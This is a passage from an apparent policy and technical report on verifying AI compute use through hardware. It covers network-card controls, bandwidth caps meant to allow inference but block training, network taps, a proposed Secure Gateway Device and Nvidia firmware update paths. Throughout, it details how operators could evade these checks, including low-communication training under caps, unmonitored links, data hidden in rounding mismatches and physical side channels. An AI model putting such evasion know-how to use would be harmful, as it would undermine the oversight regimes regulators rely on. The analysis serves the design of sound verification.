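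A regulator could make good use of this design, because one program on the DPU could set the rules for both networks. But the program would not cover NVLink, and Nvidia intends the cloud company to control the DPU. The design also offers little help with existing clusters. It depends on direct connections inside the new tray, so an operator could not reproduce it in a GB200 rack just by installing a BlueField-4. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the DPU and SuperNIC as two of six products that Nvidia developed together for the platform.

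### Replacing the card

Amazon shows that another company's network card can work with Nvidia's rack-scale systems. In July 2025, AWS began offering systems with 72 Blackwell accelerators and 28.8 terabits per second of its own networking, or 400 gigabits per second per accelerator, the same speed as Nvidia's cluster cards in the GB200. AWS announced the next generation in December in *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025).

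Amazon's example is convincing evidence that a regulator could use its own cards in new racks, but weaker evidence that it could do so in racks already in use. In Nvidia's standard GB200 tray, the network chips sit on a small board directly above the main board and share a liquid-cooled plate with the processors. Patel and colleagues explained in 2024 that a custom card would need an adapter board, more PCIe switches and a different cooling system. They also expected Amazon to need taller trays, and believed such difficulties had led Google to choose Nvidia's cards over custom ones.

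A regulator would face the same engineering work and would also have to shut down running racks to install the cards. Many older servers should be easier to convert because their network cards plug in and don't share a cooling plate with the processors.

A regulator that wanted a fully auditable card would have few options. Ramhorst and colleagues classify all the commercial DPUs they compared as closed. Their own SCENIC card is open source and uses an FPGA, so inspectors could study its design and engineers could add governance functions. It appears to the host as a standard network card and can access the memory of both Nvidia and AMD accelerators. But it is a research prototype that runs at 200 gigabits per second, half the speed of the cluster cards in a GB200 tray.

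An owner could also replace a governance card with an ordinary one. If the cards used encrypted cluster formation, replacing only a few would not help, because the ordinary cards would lack the keys to communicate with the rest. To train outside the system on 1,024 accelerators, the owner would have to replace all 1,024 cards, in 256 trays. At half an hour per tray, 16 technicians could do it in one working day.

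The regulator would notice the missing reports, as it would if an owner removed a control module. But the training job could continue, because the accelerators do not check whose network card they are using. The remedies in both cases are an enclosure or accelerators paired with the regulator's hardware.

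## Bandwidth limits between servers to permit inference and block training

Limiting the bandwidth between servers might allow inference while blocking training, which approving their connections does not do. Under such a limit, servers can communicate fast enough to answer users' requests but far too slowly to train a large model across many servers.

### From the Fixed Set to a bandwidth cap

Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, an operator assembles accelerators into a pod, where they exchange data at full speed but have only a very slow connection to anything outside. Each accelerator accepts only the other members of its pod and stops working if it detects an unauthorized member or altered firmware. Someone who owned a hundred pods would therefore struggle to combine them for one training run.

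This version requires new accelerators, since existing ones do not check their neighbors in this way. It is also awkward to maintain, because accelerators in large clusters regularly fail and every replacement would need authorization to join its pod. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible alternative, an adjustable cap on the number of connected accelerators or their total bandwidth. A regulator could raise or lower the cap depending on what each owner is permitted to do.

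A retrofit can keep the connection between servers slow without changing the accelerators. Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that limiting this connection could block training while allowing inference, and they calculated tentative limits. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on data center accelerators. Scher supervised that project, so it was not fully independent of the original proposal.

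### The estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model

The accelerators that share one copy of a large model, often dozens or more, exchange a lot of data in both training and inference. Training also requires traffic between copies. Each copy processes different data and calculates gradients, which are the adjustments that would improve each parameter, and the copies then have to average their gradients before the next step. In inference, each copy responds to its own users without exchanging data with the other copies.

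Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up 1.342 terabytes. Each copy sends and receives that amount in every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average traffic is:

2 × 1.342 × 10^12 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

For inference, they assume a node of 72 accelerators that each process up to 10,000 tokens per second, with two bytes per token:

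72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much bandwidth. Both figures are rough, but if either were wrong by a factor of ten, training would still need more than 10,000 times as much.

The scale-out cards in an NVL72 rack can together carry 3.6 terabytes per second in each direction, enough to send one set of gradients in less than half a second. At 1 megabyte per second, sending the same gradients would take 15.5 days.

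### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each had two Nvidia A100 accelerators, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers. They ran training and inference jobs and measured the traffic on this link.

| Job | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training, dense model | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model | Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB/s |
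| Text generation | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses between bursts |

The image and video tests addressed the worry that sending large files to users might look like training. Image traffic came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, but its peaks were still about 3,000 times lower than the training traffic. Videos produced less traffic because each one took much longer to compute. The image test handled only one request every two seconds, though, so a busier service could easily exceed the limit.

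The 1-megabyte limit suits these small servers but is too low for larger ones. According to the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a busy 72-accelerator rack would exceed it with text alone. The test models fit on one or two accelerators, whereas commercial services often spread a model over many servers. The regulator would have to place the limit around the whole group of servers, because a 1-megabyte limit between them would cripple the service.

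Loading a model was the one permitted activity that clearly broke the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, loading a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the model through a server that the regulator trusts, which would check it first. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction. A limiter could therefore let a large file into a pod while still limiting outgoing data, which would stop the pod from sending out its gradients.

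A program on each server did all the measuring. It read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a central database, which raised an alert when traffic exceeded 1 megabyte per second or 2 gigabytes in an hour. The program did not block any traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they do not describe a training run under such a limit.

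In their proposed procedure, the regulator supplies the program, and the owner installs it and attests that it covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its readings. However, the program runs on the owner's hardware, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. They see it mainly as a first step toward building confidence within one country. For that purpose, it helps that engineers could deploy it within a few weeks without buying hardware, and that it reports only the amount of traffic, whereas a network tap would typically record the content.

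### Amodo's limiter in the server tray

A DPU could enforce the limit without relying on software that the host controls. Amodo, a research and development company in Sheffield, England, built a prototype of this kind in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it limits the bandwidth of each server tray, and they regard its success as further evidence that interconnect limits can work. They don't describe its hardware, give measured speeds or mention any attacks on it, so their account suggests that such a limiter can be built, but not that it could resist a determined owner.

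Like controls on network cards, bandwidth limits on trays would not affect NVLink traffic, so the 18 trays of an NVL72 rack could still serve or train a model together. The limiter would have to cover the training network's cards as well as the DPU's own ports. Nvidia's BlueField Astra design should make this easier in Vera Rubin trays.

Few outside experts are available to test such devices. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Amodo's head, tomsmilton, estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification. The article proposes that the UK's AI Security Institute review pilot projects and test whether an owner can disguise training as inference. Amodo would benefit from government interest in its field, as the article acknowledges, but the case for outside testing does not depend on that.

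### Lucid's shaper at the edge of a pod

In August 2026, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposed limiting bandwidth per rack instead of per tray. Lucid would put a traffic shaper, a device that keeps a connection below a set rate, at the edge of each 72-accelerator rack and cap traffic at 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) in each direction. The 100,000 accelerators in earlier examples would need about 1,400 shapers, compared with 25,000 tray limiters. Lucid develops verification technology and has a commercial interest in the proposal. It had not yet built the system or tested it against attackers.

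The cap is far higher than the one in the July experiment because Lucid based it on the most traffic that a busy rack might need. Text requests would bring in about 1.8 megabytes per second, or 5 to 6 with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Requests full of images could raise this to 30 to 60. Lucid roughly doubled the highest figure to set the cap. A rack that served only text could probably work with a tenth of that.

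The second part of the design is a router that assigns each user request to a random rack. Racks can receive data only through this router, so one rack cannot send data directly to a specific other rack. This obstructs pipeline training, in which each rack holds one section of a model and passes its results to the rack with the next section.

Lucid's example is an owner who secretly trains a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the models that the racks are meant to serve. Training requires much more memory than inference, so a single copy would need at least 16 racks, even with the slower memory attached to the host processors. Lucid estimates the slowdown as:

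slowdown ≥ *T* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *B*)

Here *T* is the number of tokens per second that each rack could process without restrictions, *S* is the number of sections, *b* is the number of bytes that cross each boundary between sections for one token, *f* is the share of racks that can use a given piece of data, and *B* is the cap in bytes per second. The factor 2(*S* − 1) is the number of boundary crossings per token, because each token's data pass through the sections forward and then backward.

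With 16 sections, Lucid uses *T* = 12,000, *b* of about 32,000 bytes, *f* = 1/16 and *B* = 125 million. These values make training about 1,500 times slower. Compressing the data to a quarter of their size reduces the slowdown to about 370 times, close to Lucid's conservative minimum of 350. Lucid's reference run would normally occupy one rack for 110 years, or 440 racks for three months. With training 370 times slower, even 10,000 racks would take about four years to finish it.

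An AI research tool generated these estimates, and their accuracy depends on its assumptions about the secret model and on who controls the routers. If the owner could choose which racks each router served, it could put racks with the same section behind one router, and the slowdown might fall to 25. Lucid recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

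Legitimate operators would lose some flexibility. A user's next message in a conversation might go to a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Programs that search the web or run code for the model would have to run outside the rack. Lucid considers these constraints manageable for ordinary text services but much more disruptive for research.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month project to fit a traffic shaper and a programmable network card to two servers with eight H100s each. A government-funded research institute will plan attacks on this setup, including attempts to send data over hidden network routes, without showing Lucid the plan in advance. The results will be published even if the design fails. Two servers are enough to find flaws in the devices, but not to confirm the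 slowdowns that Lucid calculated for dozens of racks.

### Training that communicates rarely

The main objection to bandwidth limits is that training may not need frequent communication. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before the groups average their changes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on their two servers. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The servers exchanged no data most of the time, but when they did, they transferred 150 to 200 megabytes per second. This was far above the alert threshold, so the monitor easily detected the run.

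But this run made no attempt to slow its transfers. An owner who kept just below 2 gigabytes an hour could have moved the same 100 gigabytes in about 50 hours. Judging by its total traffic and speed, the ordinary run can't have lasted much more than an hour and a half. Staying below the limit would therefore have greatly delayed the training but not prevented it.

The delay depends mostly on the model's size. The table gives the time for one exchange in which every group sends and receives a full set of changes. Two bytes per parameter is the usual format, and half a byte represents strong compression.

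| Model and format | At 1 MB/s | At Lucid's 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| 8 billion parameters, half a byte each | 1.1 hours | 32 seconds |
| 671 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 15.5 days | 3 hours |
| 671 billion parameters, half a byte each | 3.9 days | 45 minutes |

If the groups exchange changes every 500 steps and each step takes 10 seconds, they train for 83 minutes between exchanges. At 1 megabyte per second without compression, waiting for the exchange makes training about 4 times slower for the smaller model and 270 times slower for the larger one. Compression reduces these factors to about 1.8 and 68. If the groups could also keep training while they exchanged data, the smaller model's training might not slow down. A limit of 1 megabyte per second could therefore hold back the training of a very large model, but not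 necessarily that of a small one.

Lucid's higher cap is much less effective against a 671-billion-parameter model. At Lucid's lower estimate of 8 bytes per parameter, training the model needs 5.4 terabytes of memory. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so each rack could hold a full copy. The random router would then be less of an obstacle, because every rack needs the same averaged changes. With compression, an exchange would take 45 minutes, which fits within the 83 minutes of local training.

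Lucid Computing claims that the cap and router prevent efficient training of such models across several racks, but does not claim that they stop training within one rack. The arithmetic casts doubt on this claim. However, Lucid notes that the largest public runs with infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges involved models of only about 10 billion parameters, and it is uncertain whether a much larger model would learn as well this way. A cap of 12.5 megabytes per second, enough for a rack that serves only text, would lengthen the compressed exchange to 7.5 hours and make training at least five times slower.

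Larger pods would weaken the limit in a different way, because more training could happen inside a pod, where the limit doesn't apply. One NVL72 rack would need 2.2 years to reach the EU's threshold, but a pod of eight racks could reach it in about 100 days. Larger pods also serve more users and so need a higher cap, which speeds up every exchange with other pods. A regulator should therefore limit pods to the size that the permitted models require.

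Fine-tuning can need very little bandwidth because some methods, such as LoRA, train only a small fraction of a model's weights. If an owner updated 0.1 percent of the weights in a 671-billion-parameter model, each exchange of updates between servers would take 22 minutes at 1 megabyte per second.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is harder to restrict because much of it is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that generates these attempts on its monitored accelerators and calculates the updates in a small secret data center. The developer would have to keep sending new versions of the model back to the monitored racks. At two bytes per parameter, Lucid's cap would let it send a new version of a 671-billion-parameter model every three hours, while a cap of 1 megabyte per second would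 allow one every 15.5 days. Control over model loading therefore matters as much as the cap, since a generous exception for loading would remove this delay.

### Limits in the scale-out switches

Setting the limits in the scale-out switches would avoid adding a device to every rack or tray. Operators manage these switches with software such as Nvidia's UFM. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that management software may be the easiest option for a cooperative owner, but they doubt it can enforce restrictions securely because it might give an uncooperative owner cheap ways to tamper with them.

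They also question whether a regulator could make such limits work across mixed equipment. Data centers arrange their networks differently and buy switches from several suppliers, each of which may have its own management tools. The regulator might have to adapt and test the limit for every combination, and a single unsupported switch could leave a fast route open.

Putting the limit in each switch's firmware doesn't fully solve this, because a switch receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. The 72 scale-out links of an NVL72 rack may lead to several switches, none of which can measure the rack's total traffic. The regulator could divide Lucid's cap equally among the links, allowing 1.7 megabytes per second on each. That would keep the total within the cap, but it would unnecessarily slow a rack that received most of its requests over a few links.

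A simpler option for racks that do only inference would be to unplug the 72 fast links and leave one gigabit Ethernet connection, whose top speed equals Lucid's cap. Inspectors could check the cables without trusting any switch software. The operator would have to reconnect the links before using the rack for large-scale training again.

Any approach would fail if the regulator overlooked a fast link. One 400-gigabit connection could transfer the 1.342 terabytes for a 671-billion-parameter model in 27 seconds. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few such links could carry averaged gradients between clusters, so an owner would not need to defeat the limit on every accelerator.

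Even the slow management network could be used to get around a bandwidth limit. If the owner found a way to route training data through it, the BMC ports of a rack's 18 compute trays could in principle carry 18 times Lucid's cap. The monitor in the July experiment covered only the main Ethernet connection and the links inside each server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the management networks.

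## Network taps and gateways at the edge of a cluster

A traffic shaper like Lucid Computing's limits how much data leaves a group of servers, but it doesn't record the contents. A network tap copies the traffic on a link, or a fingerprint of it, so that someone can later check whether the operator described its computing truthfully.

Stock exchanges already use taps to keep complete, timestamped records of trading, because some traders try to hide what they do. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has disclosed that it runs dozens of them, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. An exchange runs its own network, though, while a tap on an AI cluster would sit in a building that belongs to the party under suspicion.

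### From declaration to challenge

Cankaya describes a protocol between an operator and a verifier, which could be a regulator or a foreign government:

1. The operator declares what it uses the cluster for, including the code, data and models.
2. Taps that the verifier controls copy the traffic entering and leaving the machines.
3. Each tap computes a hash of the traffic, adds the time, signs the result and sends it to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
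4. Later, the verifier picks a sample of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure verification cluster, which reruns the declared computation and compares the results.

The verifier receives only hashes and cannot recover the data from them. The operator cannot substitute other data later, because the hashes would not match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which a tap computes one hash for every 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and a chatbot answers two users with 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator submits both prompts and both answers. The verification cluster reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks that they give the same hash.

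Very short data would be easy to guess from its hash. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could identify meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

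The operator also has to store everything it might be asked to produce. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-class accelerators serving users at full capacity would require 1,260 petabytes of storage a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center. Most of that volume is repetitive formatting around each token, so an operator could store far less.

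A matching hash confirms one declared job but does not rule out that the accelerators also did other work. To rule that out, the verifier needs many successful challenges and an estimate of the cluster's capacity. If the confirmed jobs would have kept the accelerators busy nearly all the time, there was little capacity left for secret ones. Secret jobs would be harder to rule out on a cluster that is often idle. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes this kind of resource accounting among its defenses, along with wiping the machines' memory.

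Encryption can also interfere with verification, because the verification cluster needs readable data. Operators usually decrypt users' traffic before it reaches the accelerators. If they encrypt internal links too, they can save the keys and hand them over after a session ends. But a trusted execution environment can hide its keys even from the operator, and then nobody can decrypt the recorded traffic. The encrypted clusters that Petrie and Aarne propose for network cards would create the same problem unless the cards released their old session keys.

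### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is a splitter in an optical fiber that diverts perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the light to a separate receiver. It has no software and cannot change or delay the data. But it weakens the signal, and some links can tolerate little additional loss. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers and concludes that even a loss of half a decibel, roughly what a 10 percent splitter causes, would measurably increase failures across a large fleet.

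Passive taps suit single-mode fiber, which operators use for longer connections. The multimode fiber common on short links loses too much signal, so an operator might have to replace both the fiber and the transceivers, the modules that convert between electrical signals and light. Cankaya estimates that doing this at one level of an existing compute network costs about 1 percent of the data center's total, compared with 0.1 percent if the buyer specifies suitable parts from the start.

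An active tap sits in the network path and forwards each packet, so it can rewrite packets or change their timing to remove hidden messages. It can also interrupt service if it fails. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators could earn $100,000 a day from answering users, so operators would want a backup for every active tap.

These differences favor active taps at the edge of the data center and passive ones inside it. A language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would hardly notice a small extra delay. Accelerators training a model together exchange far more data and are much more sensitive to delay.

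### Cost at the edge and inside the cluster

Cankaya's estimates from April 2026 cover three places for taps.

| Place | Traffic recorded | What the taps reveal | Share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data center (north-south) | All | Prompts, answers, files and remote commands | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network (east-west) | Hashes of all traffic | Models and data loaded, snapshots saved | 0.3% to 0.5% |
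| Optical links among accelerators (east-west) | Random samples | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2% to 1.5% |

The cost estimate for the edge assumes a cluster that mainly answers users. Cankaya calculates that 256 H100s produce 385,000 tokens per second and that each token travels with about 250 bytes of formatting. This amounts to 0.77 gigabits per second, which scales to about 600 gigabits per second for 200,000 accelerators. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, giving 60 terabits per second. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with 200,000 accelerators, cost about $9.3 billion.

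The hundredfold margin makes the result fairly convincing, even though Cankaya had no data on the mix of traffic at the edge of AI clusters. But the estimates cover only materials and leave out the guards, cameras and seals that would keep an operator from running a cable around the tap.

Links among accelerators carry too much data to record in full. Cankaya assumes that 256 accelerators can exchange 205 terabits per second with other groups. The taps would therefore sample the traffic, using a splitter on every fiber and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a hashing device. Recording 0.01 percent of the traffic would produce 20 gigabits per second, which one FPGA could process. The parts would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of Cankaya's $12 million estimate for the whole unit. The higher figures in the range apply to taps deeper in the network, where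 there are more links and more transceivers to replace.

For storage, the listed parts cost $35,000 to $60,000 per unit, which matches the 0.3 to 0.5 percent in the table, but Cankaya's appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent. The higher range would make sense if the operator also had to replace its storage transceivers, which would add about $40,000.

The supply of optical switches may be a bigger obstacle than their price. Covering 15 million H100-equivalents in units of 256 would take about 58,600 switches. The industry made about 10,000 in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast of a little over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with taps at the edge, adding storage taps over some months or a year, and tapping the links among accelerators over several years.

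### Copper links inside a rack

None of these taps would cover the NVLink traffic inside an NVL72 rack, which runs over copper. A splitter works on fiber because a small share of the light still carries a readable signal. At the speeds of the newest copper links, the signal can lose more than 99.99 percent of its power, and the receiver needs elaborate processing to recover the data. A copper tap would have to do the same processing and then send on a new signal.

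Cankaya considers two ways to copy the traffic, both of which depend on a chip manufacturer. The maker of the switch chip, such as Nvidia, could add an output that copies some of the traffic while it is in digital form inside the switch. This would not delay the job, but it requires a new chip. The other option is a retimer, a chip that cleans up and repeats a signal partway along a cable. Its maker would have to add an output for the recovered data, and each retimer would delay the traffic by at least 60 nanoseconds. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before either version could be manufactured.

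Until then, a job inside one rack would be visible only through the data entering and leaving the rack. Taps at the edge and on the storage network could still record the training data going in and the finished model coming out. Google's TPU pods have a similar gap on a larger scale. A pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and its two-way optical links are poorly suited to splitters, so a large training run could finish inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

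### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing packet contents does not expose every hidden message, because an operator could encode one in details that nobody recomputes, such as the exact time a packet leaves or the port number in its header (the addressing information at the front). The results of a secret job could then leave the cluster while every hash still matched.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to prevent this. It sits between the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic and the data center's internal network. A component called an active warden fills the free header fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule. A hash processor computes a fingerprint of the packets' contents, excluding the headers, and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier.

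Each side supplies some of the parts and can check the other's:

- **Random numbers:** The operator and the verifier each use their own generator. Both commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
- **Hashes:** The verifier relies on the hash processor. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends out, and the operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that no other information leaves.
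- **Timing:** The hash processor could still signal to the verifier by varying when it sends hashes, so they pass through a timing unit that the operator controls. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the unit has not altered them.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but these are simple optical parts with no processor that could hide a function. They avoid the need to prove that a factory has not tampered with a chip, which is what makes control modules so hard to verify.

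The design assumes that the cluster mainly serves language models to customers and that physical monitoring ensures all traffic passes through the device. It does not restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic, because a user's prompt can contain anything. Someone could therefore send instructions for a secret job, but the device is meant to keep the results from leaving the cluster.

An operator could still smuggle out a lot of data through the traffic the device was designed for. When a verification cluster reruns a model, small rounding differences can change the answer, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token in those mismatches. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens per second, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three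 days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1 kilobit a day.

The remedy is to make inference exactly reproducible, which is already possible with identical hardware, software and batch sizes. DeepSeek has published software that removes the dependence on batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would also have to log the settings for every job.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas one link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Speed should not be the main difficulty, because other researchers have built active wardens that work at that speed. However, those wardens assume that everyone trusts whoever runs them. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

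### Bench tests of the hashing hardware

Amodo Design, which also built the bandwidth limiter for server trays, has tested the hardware that would process a tap's copy of the traffic. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* includes measurements on a 400-gigabit link, but none of a tap itself.

Using the two fastest types of hash function, AES-GMAC and SipHash, a server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less. A BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 gigabits per second with its encryption hardware because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo notes that a separate server for every link would take up a lot of space, and it plans to try FPGAs next.

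The two fast methods may not suit the Secure Gateway Device because both rely on a secret key. The operator would need that key to recompute the hashes and check the verifier's processor, and might then be able to construct different data with the same hash. BLAKE3 needs no secret key, but it kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. FPGAs may solve this problem too. Cankaya calculates that 12 hashing circuits for SHA-3, which also needs no key, could handle 410 gigabits per second and would occupy about 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA.

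Other parts of the system are further behind. Lucid Computing reports that Amodo's own review of the field rated four of them not on track: the security of the servers that would recompute jobs, verification reporting, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Nobody had started adversarial testing of recomputation.

### Channels that bypass the taps

Taps provide little evidence unless they cover every channel out of the cluster. If an operator has one unmonitored connection, a secret job can send its results through it while the hashes from all the others still match. Full coverage is easiest at the edge of a data center because only a few fibers leave the building. Inside, some operators run management, storage and user traffic through shared switches, so the verifier would have to trace many more routes. Taps also cannot help with a data center the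 verifier does not know about.

Data can also travel without cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week desk study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the alternatives. The speeds below come from published experiments and the study's estimates, and are often for specialized equipment operating over short distances.

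| Channel | Possible speed | General defense |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | 100 kb/s through a concrete wall | Metal enclosure, jamming and receivers |
| Sound in air | 180 kb/s over 6 meters | Enclosure and inspections |
| Vibration in solids | 17 Mb/s through 6 cm of steel | Gaps between racks and vibration isolation |
| Power cables | Several Mb/s | Filters and added noise |
| Cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s or more | A break in the water column and grounding |
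| Hidden signals in optical fiber | Several Mb/s | Converting light to electrical signals and back |
| Smuggled storage devices | Depends on the device | Guards, cameras and searches |

The study accepts a few kilobits per second through these channels, because blocking them completely would be much more expensive. At 5 kilobits per second, moving a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take more than three years. Even training that communicates rarely would be impractical. One compressed exchange of updates for an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes about an hour at 1 megabyte per second, would take 74 days.

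Text needs much less bandwidth, however. At 16 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second could carry about 300 tokens per second, or 27 million a day, far more than someone would need to smuggle out the answers to a few important research questions. The allowance therefore works much better for rules about training or copying models than for a ban on particular uses.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight NVL72 racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their price. For 200,000 accelerators, the total would be roughly $12 million to $52 million, compared with less than $1 million for Cankaya's edge taps. The price of power filters is the largest uncertainty. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. Nobody has built or attacked the proposed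 combination of defenses.

### Detection without prevention

Taps detect violations but do not prevent them. An active gateway can remove hidden messages from the traffic it forwards, but neither it nor a passive tap stops an accelerator from computing. The verifier may not discover a violation until it challenges the relevant hashes after the job has finished.

In return, the verifier does not have to trust the accelerator or its firmware. The same taps could monitor chips from Nvidia, Google or a Chinese manufacturer, since they record traffic on links outside the chip. Except on copper links, they require no help from the accelerator's maker. Because the verification cluster works with the actual prompts and answers, the taps can also support rules about what a model is used for, which a BMC or a power meter cannot.

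These benefits depend on the operator wanting to appear compliant. An operator who no longer cares about being caught could run a cable around the taps or refuse to answer a challenge. The verifier would quickly notice the missing hashes, but the accelerators would keep working. Even if the verifier could cut the connection at the edge, a training run that already had its data could continue without that connection.

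## Nvidia's HGX boards and NVL72 racks as control points

Network taps work without the accelerator maker's help, but they cannot stop a job. Nvidia might be able to stop one, because it designs the boards and racks around its accelerators and signs much of their firmware. A control in this equipment could also reach NVLink, which network cards cannot. But it would require cooperation from Nvidia and from every owner who had to install the update.

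### What Nvidia supplies and what the server maker adds

Nvidia sells many of its accelerators to server makers on a finished board called HGX, which holds eight GPUs and the switches that connect them. Nvidia's Fabric Manager guide (2019), since updated for newer boards, shows how the design has changed.

| HGX board | GPUs | NVLink switches | Can join a second board over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
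| A100 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| H100 and H200 | 8 | 4 | No |
| B200 and B300 | 8 | 2 | No |

The server maker adds the host processors, the power supplies and the ordinary BMC. Nvidia's own DGX servers are divided the same way. According to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, the DGX H100 has its GPUs, NVLink switches and a second management controller, the HMC, on one tray, and its host processors and the server's BMC on a separate motherboard tray.

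Other parts of the GPU tray also have their own firmware. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* lists a PCIe switch, a programmable chip, retimers made by Astera Labs and an external root of trust (ERoT). The ERoT is a separate chip like those on replaceable control modules. Nvidia documents that an ERoT checks the BMC's firmware on IGX, a different product, and the one on an HGX board probably works similarly.

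Nvidia's design for the NVL72 covers the whole rack. The GB200 partition guide by Nvidia (2025) treats the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays as a single NVLink network. Each switch tray has its own processor and operating system for managing the switches, and a separate BMC. A program called NMX-Controller manages the rack's entire NVLink network, according to Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management*.

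Server makers sell their own versions of the rack, such as Lenovo's GB300 NVL72. The partition guide covers only the GB200, so applying its details to the newer GB300 and Vera Rubin racks is an inference.

### Who can sign an update and who can install it

The parts of an HGX server run code from different companies, and only some of it is under Nvidia's control.

| Code | Who probably controls it | Basis |
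|---|---|---|
| GPU, NVLink switch and HMC firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia issues the packages, and a B300 package is labeled "prod-signed" |
| Retimer firmware | Unclear | Astera Labs makes the chip, but Nvidia lists its firmware with the tray's |
| Server BMC and host startup firmware | The server maker, which is Nvidia for DGX | These parts are outside the HGX board |
| Fabric Manager | The owner | It is a program that an administrator installs and can stop |

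The first row is partly an inference. The label comes from an example in Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*, and secure boot normally accepts only the manufacturer's signature. Outsiders would struggle to check the details because Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists the management specification for the Hopper (H100-generation) board only by its document number in NVOnline, the company's partner portal.

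An update for a DGX H100 reaches the board as follows:

1. The operator downloads the package from Nvidia's support portal.
2. The operator uploads it through the server's BMC, using the BMC's address, a user name and a password. A command on the host is another option.
3. The BMC passes it on to the board. In a GB300 compute tray, according to Lenovo, updating the HMC also updates the processor and GPU firmware.
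4. The components check the signature and store the new code.
5. The operator restarts the server. New ERoT firmware takes effect only after all the power supplies have lost power.

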